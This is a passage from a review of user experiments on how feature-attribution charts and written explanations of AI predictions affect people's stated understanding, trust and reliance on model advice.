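Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a task where prior knowledge didn't help. Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether a simulated AI would put it in class A or class B. The class depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained a peak for A and a valley for B. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find, so a heat map in the style of a feature attribution highlighted it. Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then made predictions for 20 more without feedback.

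The researchers varied how accurate the heat map was. For one group it covered exactly the right stretch, and for the others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was right. On the 20 test lines, where guessing gives 50%, participants averaged 69% correct with the exact heat map and 63%, 54% and 53% with the shifted ones.

Stated understanding fell much less. With the exact heat map, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI works. With the two least accurate heat maps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although nobody in those groups got more than 75% of the predictions right and most were close to guessing.

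People's ratings of the explanation went together with their test scores only when the heat map was exact. In that group, the correlations between scores and five ratings ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, while in the other groups most were near zero. Weak correlations were almost inevitable for the two least accurate heat maps, because people in those groups hardly differed in how well they understood the AI. If everyone guesses on 20 two-way questions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and the actual figures were only 13 and 12.5. But in the group with 85% accuracy, the standard deviation was 18 points, too much for luck alone. Some people in that group understood the AI much better than others, yet most of the ratings were still nearly unrelated to the scores.

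A loan officer can't check whether her SHAP or LIME bars describe the model accurately. If they are somewhat inaccurate, her rating of her own understanding may be a poor guide to whether she can predict the model. But the task in Baer and colleagues' experiment was artificial, and the analysis of ratings was exploratory. Every participant also received a heat map, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated themselves without one.

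Technical training doesn't solve the problem. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, gave LIME or SHAP explanations of a housing-price model to 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The researchers hid the names of the inputs because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates. At the end, they asked participants how confident they had been.

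More confident people scored better with SHAP but not with LIME, where the median comprehension score was 10 for people with high confidence, 14 for average and 11 for low. Experienced and confident LIME users often answered faster and did worse than those who took their time. Each confidence group had only six to ten people, so this is weak evidence that SHAP helps people judge their own knowledge better than LIME does.

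Another result from the same experiment is harder to dismiss. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two test cases they had found more difficult. Fifteen said the second was easier, but none of them answered its questions correctly. One participant said that by the second case it was clear how to use the charts. Apparently, practice had made the charts feel familiar, and people mistook that familiarity for understanding the case.

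### Reading the chart and knowing what it leaves out

Part of the problem may be that people judge their understanding by how easily they can read the chart. Someone who finds it easy to read has probably read it correctly, but may still not know what can't be inferred from it.

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people in two experiments on SHAP charts of predicted house prices. Each person saw two of three designs:

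- a plain bar chart
- a waterfall plot, which lines the bars up end to end from the base value to the prediction
- a force plot, which packs them into a single strip, with the inputs that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other

The questions were about what the chart shows, so they tested whether people could read an explanation but not whether they could predict the model's output. The regression for the first experiment implies that a typical person with a bar chart had about an 87% chance of correctly answering questions about which inputs mattered most. The chance was about 44% for questions about whether an input raises or lowers the price, and about 49% for questions about how inputs add up. The waterfall plot, which is designed to show that the bars add up, did no better than the bar chart.

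In one question, people had to say what would happen to the predicted price if an input increased. SHAP values alone can't answer this, but 91% of people said that the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime makes a house cheaper. Such an answer may be right about houses, but it is still a guess about the model, and the chart makes people feel that they read the answer there.

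People who found a chart more informative did tend to score higher. In the first experiment, the force plot got both lower ratings and lower scores than the bar chart, so a designer relying on ratings alone would have correctly rejected it. But when Collaris and colleagues combined the two experiments, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative and scored slightly worse.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) deliberately separated the two kinds of knowledge. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. One was a chart of global feature importance, which has no plus or minus signs. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

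The importance chart showed, for example, whether glucose was the most important input, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk. With this chart, 68% of people were right about the statement that it gave enough information to judge. Far fewer recognised when it didn't give enough information. Even with counterfactual explanations, which did best in this respect, only 39% correctly chose "cannot infer".

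When the importance chart could settle whether a statement was true, people who judged the statement correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. When the chart couldn't settle it, people who wrongly thought they had an answer were more confident than those who saw that they didn't. The same reversal appeared when people saw the model's full structure, but it was not significant for the other two explanations.

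"Cannot infer" is also the natural choice for someone who is unsure, so some of the unconfident people who got it right may not have spotted any limit in the chart. The reversal therefore probably overstates how strongly lower confidence is linked to real insight. But this ambiguity doesn't account for the main finding that most people drew conclusions the explanations didn't support. These explanations were accurate, unlike the deliberately empty "placebic" kind, so people went wrong without anyone misleading them.

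The format of an explanation can also change ratings. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Vivek and colleagues (2024) explained the output of a cancer-risk calculator to 99 members of the public and 69 medical students. They compared SHAP charts with explanations from occlusion, a simpler attribution method that resets one input to a baseline value and measures how much the prediction changes. The occlusion explanations were either charts or sentences, such as one stating how much heavy smoking had raised the risk compared with not smoking.

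Members of the public rated their understanding of the explanation, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 5.67 for SHAP charts, 5.62 for occlusion charts and 6.57 for occlusion text. Occlusion, the simpler method, therefore raised their ratings only when it was presented as text. The students' ratings were 6.18, 6.81 and 6.73, in the same order, and only the difference between occlusion text and SHAP charts was significant.

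Rago and colleagues then asked people which of four definitions described the percentages in the explanation. People did no better with occlusion than with SHAP. The results imply that a typical member of the public chose correctly about 32% of the time for SHAP and 25% for occlusion, where guessing would give 25%. The students chose correctly about 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for occlusion, and only the 39% was clearly above chance. People who rated their understanding at six or seven out of ten mostly could not identify what the percentages meant.

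The definition test did not compare text with charts, because Rago and colleagues combined the text and chart versions of occlusion. The experiment therefore doesn't show that text makes people feel they understand without helping them. Text did help with a simpler task. When members of the public were asked to name the most important factor for a low-risk patient, 90% got it right with text, against 57% with the occlusion chart and 45% with the SHAP chart, whose bars were very short. The higher ratings for text may reflect a real improvement in reading the explanation, but they don't show that people knew what its numbers meant.

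### When people understand more than they think

So far the error has mostly been overconfidence, but people can also understand more without rating their understanding higher. The usual example is *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng and colleagues, 2019), an experiment on a university admissions algorithm. According to Xuan and colleagues, people scored better on tests when they could either interact with the algorithm or see its inner workings. However, seeing the inner workings did not raise their ratings of their own understanding, possibly because there was too much information.

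Rago and colleagues summarise the same experiment differently, saying that showing people the inner workings did not increase understanding compared with hiding them. That would fit the ratings but not the test scores. Cheng and colleagues report in their own abstract that both interactive explanations and those that show the inner workings can improve comprehension, so it is more likely that scores rose without a matching rise in ratings. However, this evidence is about showing people the inside of an algorithm, which attributions do not do.

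Jalali and colleagues saw something similar with attributions. After a first round of predictions, they showed participants extra explanations of cases the model had got wrong and of contrasting cases. Eight SHAP users then scored higher but said the charts had confused them very much. One complained of "too many bars and numbers". Practice could account for some of the improvement, because participants were answering the same questions about the same test cases for the second time. Even so, feeling confused did not mean they were doing worse.

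The heat-map experiment also shows that people can predict an AI's decisions without being able to describe the pattern it uses. With exact heat maps, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of them described the pattern correctly. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. A person who tries to explain the model and fails may conclude that she doesn't understand it, even though she can predict it well. This matters for Chromik and colleagues' experiments because writing an explanation first lowered ratings in their moderated group.

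### What a fall in ratings can mean

Stated and tested understanding can combine in four ways:

| | Scores well on a test | Scores badly on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Rates her understanding high | Justified confidence | Illusion of understanding |
| Rates her understanding low | Unrecognised understanding | Justified doubt |

When a loan officer's rating falls from high to low, she could be making any of four moves between these states.

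A user may go from an illusion of understanding to justified doubt when she learns that she can't predict the model, even though she couldn't predict it before either. This probably explains most of the fall in stated understanding that Chromik and colleagues measured, since people lowered their ratings just after learning that they had got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

She may instead go from an illusion of understanding to understanding she doesn't recognise. This could happen if her second chart contradicts the rule she drew from the first and her predictions improve. A designer who removed the second chart to restore her rating would make her worse at her job.

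A fall in her rating is less welcome if she could already predict the model well. A cluttered chart may lower her confidence without making her predictions worse, which moves her from justified confidence to unrecognised understanding. Or the chart may mislead her, so that her predictions get worse along with her rating and she ends up with justified doubt.

The rating looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test people before and after the rating falls. Chromik and colleagues tested their participants only once, shortly before the final fall, so nobody knows whether the people who felt they understood the model less had become better at predicting it.

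## What attributions do to stated trust and to reliance

People's stated trust in a model can differ from how much they rely on it. A loan company probably cares more about appropriate reliance than about either, meaning that its officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. SHAP bars could change any one of these three without changing the others.

### Following the model, and following it when it is right

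To measure appropriate reliance, researchers often have people answer twice, once before they see the model's advice and once after. With only the final answer, a researcher can't tell an officer who gave way to the model from one who would have refused the loan anyway. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

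- how often people drop a wrong first answer when the model gives them the right one
- how often people keep a right first answer when the model gives them a wrong one

Suppose the officer reviews 100 files. She would decide 70 correctly on her own, and the model is right about 80. They disagree about 30 files, and the model is right about 20 of those. When she sees only the model's verdict, she switches to it in 30% of the disagreements, whether or not the model is right. Adding a chart might raise that share to half. A better chart would make her switch more often only when the model is right.

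| What the officer sees | Right advice she gives way to (of 20) | Wrong advice she gives way to (of 10) | Files decided correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 6 | 3 | 73 |
| Verdict and a chart that persuades | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Verdict and a chart that informs | 10 | 3 | 77 |

The persuasive chart makes her follow more wrong advice, but she still decides more files correctly because the model is right in most of their disagreements. If she were right in 20 of the 30 disagreements instead, the same chart would reduce her correct files from 77 to 75. For yes-or-no decisions, deferring to the model more often, regardless of whether its advice is right, helps if the model is more accurate than the person and hurts if it is less accurate. An experimenter's choice of how accurate to make the model therefore largely determines whether extra reliance looks good or bad.

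### Trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, recruited 300 people, of whom 298 finished, to play staff in a university's student support office. Each person judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Half the participants saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction, coloured red or green to roughly imitate a local attribution. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

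The correlation between people's trust ratings and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35), so trust ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer first, so Spillner and colleagues could exclude cases where people agreed with the AI by coincidence. When the AI contradicted them, these participants switched to its answer 35% of the time, and the correlation between switching and trust was again a weak 0.25. People who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust but followed the AI about as often as everyone else.

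The explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI, or on how often they followed it when it was wrong. Their effect on stated trust depended on whether people answered before seeing the AI's prediction. Among those who did, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction straight away, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Neither difference is significant by itself, judging by a simple comparison of the published averages, but the two differed significantly from each other (p < 0.01). If this pattern holds up in other experiments, it could explain some of the disagreement about whether explanations raise trust, since researchers use different orders.

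*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with written explanations, found a stronger correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI across all participants. Within each group, however, people who trusted the AI more tended to follow it less, with correlations of −0.35, −0.17 (not significant) and −0.35. This can happen when groups with higher average trust also follow the AI more, even though the more trusting members of each group follow it less. A correlation across a whole sample can therefore mislead a company that wants to know which of its officers will follow the model.

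An earlier experiment seems to show trust and reliance moving in opposite directions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They then saw the predictions of a pretend AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read a reason for each prediction. ChatGPT had written these reasons around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, so they were not attributions and had nothing to do with how any model worked.

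People who read the baseless reasons reported more trust than people who read no reasons, with medians of −0.22 and −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. But fewer of them changed an answer to match the AI (7 of 40, compared with 10 of 40).

This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 31 people answered the trust questions, and none of these differences was statistically significant. On average, people in both groups switched in just 8% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. By chance, the group with explanations had done better before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%), so its members had more reason to stick to their answers. The experiment gives a good reason to measure trust and reliance separately, but it doesn't show that bad explanations cause them to diverge.

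### Attributions often leave reliance unchanged

There was little early evidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then choose between their own guess and an AI's. One group saw a bar chart of Shapley values with each prediction. The researchers hoped people would take a chart with no long bars as a sign that the prediction was uncertain.

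The attribution chart didn't seem to change how much people relied on the AI. People who saw the chart switched to the AI's prediction about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and they were no better at switching mainly when the AI was confident. However, only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could have missed all but a very large effect.

A plain confidence score worked better, because people who saw one switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was confident. But it did not make their final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, so when they had good reason to doubt its answer, they had no better answer of their own.

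Casolin and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 274 people named the species of bird in 12 photographs. Participants had reference pictures and an AI that was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw a SHAP image highlighting the pixels that influenced that answer. A third saw two similar photographs from the AI's training data, and a fourth saw similar photographs with SHAP highlighting.

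| What came with the AI's answer | Wrong first answers changed to match right advice | Right first answers kept against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 89% |
| SHAP | 33% | 84% |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% |
| Similar photographs with SHAP | 50% | 73% |

With SHAP, people accepted right advice and resisted wrong advice slightly less often than with no explanation, but neither difference was significant. The published figures imply that the true effect is between −20 and +4 percentage points for accepting right advice, and between −13 and +3 for resisting wrong advice. SHAP therefore probably did not help much on this task, and it may have done moderate harm.

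The photographs had a clearer effect. People who saw them gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted right advice more often than people who saw SHAP alone. This resembles the persuasive chart in the loan example. A reader who saw only this experiment's finding that "explanations increase overreliance" could easily blame SHAP instead of the photographs.

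Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, measured reliance differently. Their 236 participants first estimated the prices of 20 Dutch houses while seeing an AI's prediction. Depending on their group, they also saw SHAP scores, one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation, or no explanation. For another 20 houses, they guessed what the AI would predict, then saw its prediction and any explanation. For the last 30 houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the AI. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

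People who had seen feature attributions (SHAP scores) for 40 cases relied on the AI no more than people who had seen no explanations, measured by how often they delegated the task to it. They were also no better at guessing its predictions, which was the test of understanding.

One kind of explanation did increase reliance by giving ranges of values for a house's features that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000. People who had seen these ranges chose the AI more often, provided they could see all the facts about the house, but they too were not measurably better at guessing the AI's predictions. Relying on it more probably still improved their estimates, since people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves.

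This design differs slightly from the loan officer's situation because participants saw neither the AI's estimate nor an explanation of it when they decided whether to delegate. The result suggests that having seen SHAP charts earlier doesn't make people more willing to delegate, but it is weaker evidence about an officer who has a chart on her screen when she decides. Spillner and colleagues' experiment with students and Casolin and colleagues' experiment with birds are closer to her case, and attributions had no significant effect on reliance in those experiments either.

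Some experiments did find benefits. Casolin and colleagues cite an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which feature-based explanations helped people accept right advice about how to classify texts but didn't change how well they resisted wrong advice. Wang and Yin found a small improvement in both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. These tasks involved words or tables of facts, while Casolin and colleagues used photographs. Perhaps people can make better use of a highlighted word than a highlighted patch of feathers, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

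### Two experiments that found harm

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, *Decision Support Systems*, 2026) reports an experiment that used real SHAP attributions. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice. The advice came with SHAP bars for 102 of them. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it correct on only half of the cars in the experiment. Participants never learned how well they or the AI had done.

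Matschak and colleagues were most interested in harmful switches, where a person abandons a right answer for wrong advice. They report a chain of effects:

1. People who saw SHAP bars rated the AI as more transparent, on statements such as "I could understand why and how this AI makes the recommendations".
2. People who rated it as more transparent also rated it as more competent, and held it more responsible for the outcome.
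3. People who gave it higher ratings for competence and responsibility made more harmful switches.

Transparency was also directly linked to fewer harmful switches, but the links through trust and responsibility outweighed this effect. The researchers conclude that explanations can increase overreliance by making the AI look competent and accountable.

However, only the SHAP bars were assigned at random, and the simple comparison between people who saw them and people who didn't is much less striking. People who saw the bars made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars and about 0.1 more helpful ones, and rated the AI's competence about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. Seeing the bars correlated at 0.105 with harmful switches, 0.039 with helpful ones and 0.097 with trust in the AI's competence. In a sample of 200, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant,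 so any of these differences could be due to chance.

The rest of the chain consists of correlations between people's answers and their behaviour, and people filled in the questionnaire after the task. Someone who had already deferred to the AI several times might call it competent because that makes her choices look sensible. The chain is a plausible account of how SHAP could do harm, but it is not good evidence that SHAP did.

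The choice of an AI that was right only half the time also matters, because anyone who could judge car prices better than chance would get fewer answers right by following it more. Across both groups, the average participant gave up one right answer and corrected 0.6 wrong ones, so the advice lowered the average score by about 0.4 correct answers.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, 2026) provides stronger evidence of harm. In the experiment, 218 people read the CVs of six job applicants and rated how well each one suited a job, from 0 to 100%. They also saw an AI's score for each applicant, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants saw a bar chart with each score, showing how much each of five qualifications had counted for or against the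 applicant.

The researchers drew these charts by hand in the style of a local attribution. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against him, although his CV showed it was above average. Anyone who checked the bars against the CV had a good chance of catching the mistake, which is why Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to help.

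The charts had the opposite effect. When the score was accurate, they made almost no difference to people's ratings of the applicants. When the score was too low, participants noticed a problem, since on average they moved 27 points away from it, compared with 15 for accurate scores. But people who saw a chart corrected the low scores less than people who did not.

The charts left stated trust (a correlation of −0.04) and ratings of the AI's competence essentially unchanged, while stated understanding rose from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. A designer who looked only at the questionnaires would have learned that people felt better informed and no more trusting, but would have missed that they were giving more weight to bad scores.

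This finding came from an exploratory analysis, after the planned one had found no sign that charts helped people notice errors. Hunsicker and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between accurate and inaccurate scores, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.007, which is still significant but weaker evidence. The study is also limited because its hand-drawn bars always supported the wrong score. When a real model makes a mistake, its SHAP bars might look odd enough to make people suspicious, or they might look as reasonable as usual.

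### Written reasons are more persuasive

Some of the most quoted evidence that explanations increase overreliance doesn't involve attributions. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more if they put more points on the right diagnosis. Half of the students also read a clinical reason for the advice, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

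According to the abstract, the written reasons raised accuracy, measured as the probability a student gave to the correct diagnosis, by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. The paper's table of results shows larger effects, with accuracy rising from 87.4% to 93.7% (6.3 points) when the AI was right and falling from 14.3% to 9.4% (4.9 points) when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They put the overall gain at about three points, which fits the table, while the abstract's figures would give about two.

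Either way, the students became more accurate on average because the AI was right about 73% of the time. But the AI's reasons made its advice more convincing whether it was right or wrong. When students had the right diagnosis and the AI had a wrong one, reading its reasons cut their final accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. When students were wrong and the AI was right, its reasons raised their accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%.

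If the effects in the table stayed the same size, written reasons would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. With the figures in the abstract, the threshold would be about 52%. This calculation treats all changes in accuracy as equally important. A hospital might not, because misdiagnosing a dangerous illness can do far more harm than correctly diagnosing a mild one does good.

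The overall rate of appropriate reliance can rise simply because people follow a mostly accurate AI more often, as the officer did with her persuasive chart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised that rate by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is not a significant difference.

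### When reliance rises, and whether that helps

Reliance seems most likely to rise when an explanation gives people something they can treat as a reason or as evidence, such as a clinical argument or a similar photograph. Attribution scores usually raise it less, perhaps because they are harder to turn into an argument for the AI's answer, or because checking them takes effort that people would rather avoid. Hunsicker and colleagues' charts are an exception. They may have been more persuasive than most because they showed only five familiar qualifications and every bar matched something that people could find on the CV.

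Explanations also affect some people more than others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared text, bar charts, highlighting and no explanation. Text and bar charts made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but mainly if they had no experience with AI. These people switched 77% of the time with text and 73% with bar charts, compared with 51% and 53% among people with experience. A loan officer new to AI tools is therefore probably easier to sway with a chart than a colleague who has used them for years. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the reasons had their largest effects on students whose first diagnosis was right when the AI's was wrong, or the reverse, because these students had the most room to change their minds.

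Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which extra reliance on an AI helped people spot deceptive texts. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people alone only 51%. Explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong, and this improved their decisions because the AI was so much more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, the gap between the AI and people was only about ten points, so people had far less to gain from following the AI blindly.

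To find out whether extra reliance has improved its lending, the loan company would have to compare the model's record with its officers' own record on the same files, rather than ask the officers how much they trust the model. It should preferably make this comparison separately for different kinds of applicant. A model that beats the officers overall may still do worse on self-employed applicants, for example, and bars that make its advice more convincing would then lead to worse decisions about them. If approving a bad loan costs much more than refusing a good one, the company would also have to weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

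## Experiments that measured understanding and trust together

A loan officer could feel she understands a model less and still trust it more, or follow it more often. To show that attributions cause this, an experimenter would have to randomly assign officers to see either the risk score with its bars or the score alone. Compared with officers who saw only the score, those who saw the bars would have to rate their own understanding lower, and either rate their trust higher or follow the model more often. Both differences would have to be larger than chance would plausibly produce.

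No experiment seems to meet this standard, whether in a journal, at a conference or in a student thesis. This is only weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist, because few researchers have looked for it and it would be hard to detect. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting each of the two changes, its chance of detecting both is only a little over 60%. To have that chance with effects of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need almost 400 people in each group, far more than most experiments in this field have.

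Chance alone can easily make understanding appear to fall while trust appears to rise. In the signature experiment by Hamm and colleagues, ratings of the system's clarity and ratings of trust had a correlation of about 0.36. With that correlation, even if attributions had no effect on either rating, the group that saw them would have a lower average for understanding and a higher average for trust in about 19% of experiments. Finding this pattern in the averages is therefore weak evidence of a real effect unless both differences are significant.

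### The nearest cases

The closest design is from Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 and 711 people. Participants read facts about 12 couples who had met through speed dating and guessed how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then went through the couples again and could change their answers after seeing predictions from an AI that was about 79% accurate.

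Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of six versions of the second round. The AI's prediction appeared alone, with a SHAP chart of what influenced the model's predictions overall, or with a LIME chart of what influenced its prediction for that couple. In half of the versions, people also got outcome feedback, meaning they learned after each answer whether the couple had gone on a second date.

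They measured reliance as the share of the distance that people moved towards the AI:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first answer} - \text{final answer}}{\text{first answer} - \text{AI's answer}}$$

Moving halfway to the AI's answer gives 0.5, moving away from it gives a negative number, and overshooting it gives more than 1. Ahn and colleagues left out cases where a person's first answer was within 15 points of the AI's, since the slider moved in steps of 5 and small adjustments were difficult. They call this measure behavioural trust, but it measures reliance, and they did not ask people how much they trusted the AI.

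Among people without outcome feedback, LIME charts raised reliance by 0.13 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. Neither result is significant by itself (p = 0.059 and p = 0.109), and Ahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that explanations produced no robust improvement. When they pooled the two experiments using three other cut-offs for leaving out cases, the rise was between 0.08 and 0.15 standard deviations. It was significant with two of the three cut-offs, including the 5-point one they had planned to use, so a very small rise in reliance is more likely than none. Outcome feedback had about twice the effect, at 0.30 and 0.27 standard deviations.

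At the end, participants answered the question "Having experienced the AI system, was it easy to understand?" on a scale from 1 (extremely difficult) to 5 (extremely easy). The average was above 4 in eleven of the twelve groups. It was slightly below 4 in the group in the first experiment that had both LIME charts and outcome feedback.

The published coefficients imply that the group in this exception also relied on the AI about 0.17 standard deviations more than the group with feedback and no chart. Its members therefore found the AI slightly harder to understand but followed it slightly more, which fits the pattern of felt understanding falling while trust rises. The pattern did not recur in the second experiment, where people with charts and feedback gave an average rating above 4 and relied on the AI about as much as people with feedback alone.

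The low rating is probably due to chance. Ahn and colleagues report no significance test for it. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is plausible for a five-point scale, chance alone would put the lowest of twelve groups this size about 0.13 points below the overall average. The question is also a poor measure of stated understanding. People who saw only the AI's percentages still gave ratings above 4, although they knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they were presumably judging whether the screen was easy to use.

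The closest results come from a master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019). It asked 327 people to imagine that they moderated social media and had to identify offensive tweets with the help of a classifier. The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. For each classifier, some people saw highlights on four words that had influenced its decision, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlighting. Highlighting is similar to feature attribution, but it shows which inputs mattered without giving each one a number.

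People reported the most trust in the 97% classifier when it had no highlighting, but they were more willing to follow it when it came with truthful highlighting.

This divergence is between trust and reliance, not between understanding and trust. In the comparison Papenmeier emphasises, stated understanding and trust moved together. With the 76% classifier, people who saw random words rated both their understanding and trust lower than people who saw truthful highlighting.

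The evidence on reliance is also thin. Papenmeier's main measure of it counts how often people gave up a right answer to follow a wrong prediction. Each person saw 15 tweets, chosen so that a classifier's accuracy on them was within ten percentage points of its overall accuracy, so people using the 97% classifier saw at most one wrong prediction each. The nine groups had about 36 people each, so each group using that classifier saw a few dozen wrong predictions at most. The classifier that was nearly always wrong even scored higher on this measure than the 97% classifier without highlighting, most likely because it gave people many more chances to follow a mistake.

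*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) found a somewhat similar result among clinicians who received treatment recommendations from an AI. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful when the recommendation came with a feature explanation than when they saw only text, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But the AI and its explanations also made the patient's case seem more difficult.

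A loan officer could have the same experience. If the bars showed a short job tenure that she had overlooked, the file might seem less clear-cut, and she might be glad of the model's help. But these clinicians were rating the difficulty of the case, and a person can find a patient's condition puzzling while feeling that she understands the software perfectly well. The difficulty test also compared all four versions of the screen at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding an explanation to a recommendation.

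### The missing half of the claim

In most experiments that compared attributions with no explanation, stated understanding rose or stayed about the same. For instance, it rose in the experiments by Hunsicker and colleagues and by Matschak and colleagues. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), explanations based on Shapley values increased understanding compared with no explanation. The explanations also made people think they knew how to change an input to get the outcome they wanted, when they couldn't anticipate what the model would do.

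The drop in ratings that Chromik and colleagues measured doesn't count as an example, because they did not measure trust.

The other half of the claim, that reliance rises, has somewhat more support. Hunsicker and colleagues' charts made people rely more on scores that were too low. But those people also felt that they understood the model better, so the result is an example of false reassurance. Nobody seems to have produced an experiment in which measured understanding falls, which is needed to show that people can understand less and rely more.

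### Did written reasons make an AI seem more complex?

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to choose which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs of meals, participants first chose alone, then saw an AI's choice, and then saw the same choice with one of six kinds of support. One group of 18 got a short written reason, for example that a meal contained fewer carbohydrates.

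The paper reports that written reasons raised the system's perceived complexity from 5.11 to 5.78 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.008) and its perceived reliability from 4.72 to 5.56 (p = 0.048). If this is right, people considered the AI more reliable even though they found it harder to follow.

However, the complexity result is probably the wrong way round. In the questionnaire printed at the end of the paper, people rated how "clear and understandable" the AI's assistance was from 1 (very complex) to 7 (very simple), so a rise from 5.11 to 5.78 means they found the AI clearer. The paper interprets the scale this way elsewhere, when it concludes from averages of 5.94 and 6.22 in a group with labelled pictures of the food that complexity remained low and people found the system easy to use.

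If the printed scale is correct, clarity and reliability rose together. Consistent with this, one group's clarity rating fell from 5.33 to 4.06 (p = 0.008) and its stated trust fell from 5.06 to 4.28 (p = 0.032). The paper is inconsistent about which group this was. Its table gives these figures for people who saw a chart of their own and the AI's past performance, while its text assigns the same p-values to people who answered questions written by the AI.

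The experiment would be weak evidence even without this confusion. Before the task, people rated how easy it was to interact with whatever AI they normally used, such as ChatGPT. Afterwards, they rated the meal adviser. Chen and colleagues compared the two ratings, but these could differ because the meal adviser was a simpler product, whether or not it gave reasons. No group did the whole task without extra support, so there is nothing to compare the change with.

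Reliability is also different from trust. In the group with written reasons, stated trust fell from 5.17 to 4.89, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.368). The experiment's results do not support the claim that people may trust what they find complex, though a designer who read only the headline could cite them as proof of it.

### When both ratings rise

Other experiments give clearer evidence that ratings of trust and understanding rise together. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people saw an AI's recommendations either alone or with explanations. The explanations were either inductive (based on examples) or deductive (based on rules), so none were feature attributions. The average trust rating was 3.56 with explanations and 3.17 without them (p = 0.0008). The average rating for self-reported understanding was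 3.84 with explanations and 3.67 without them (p = 0.009).

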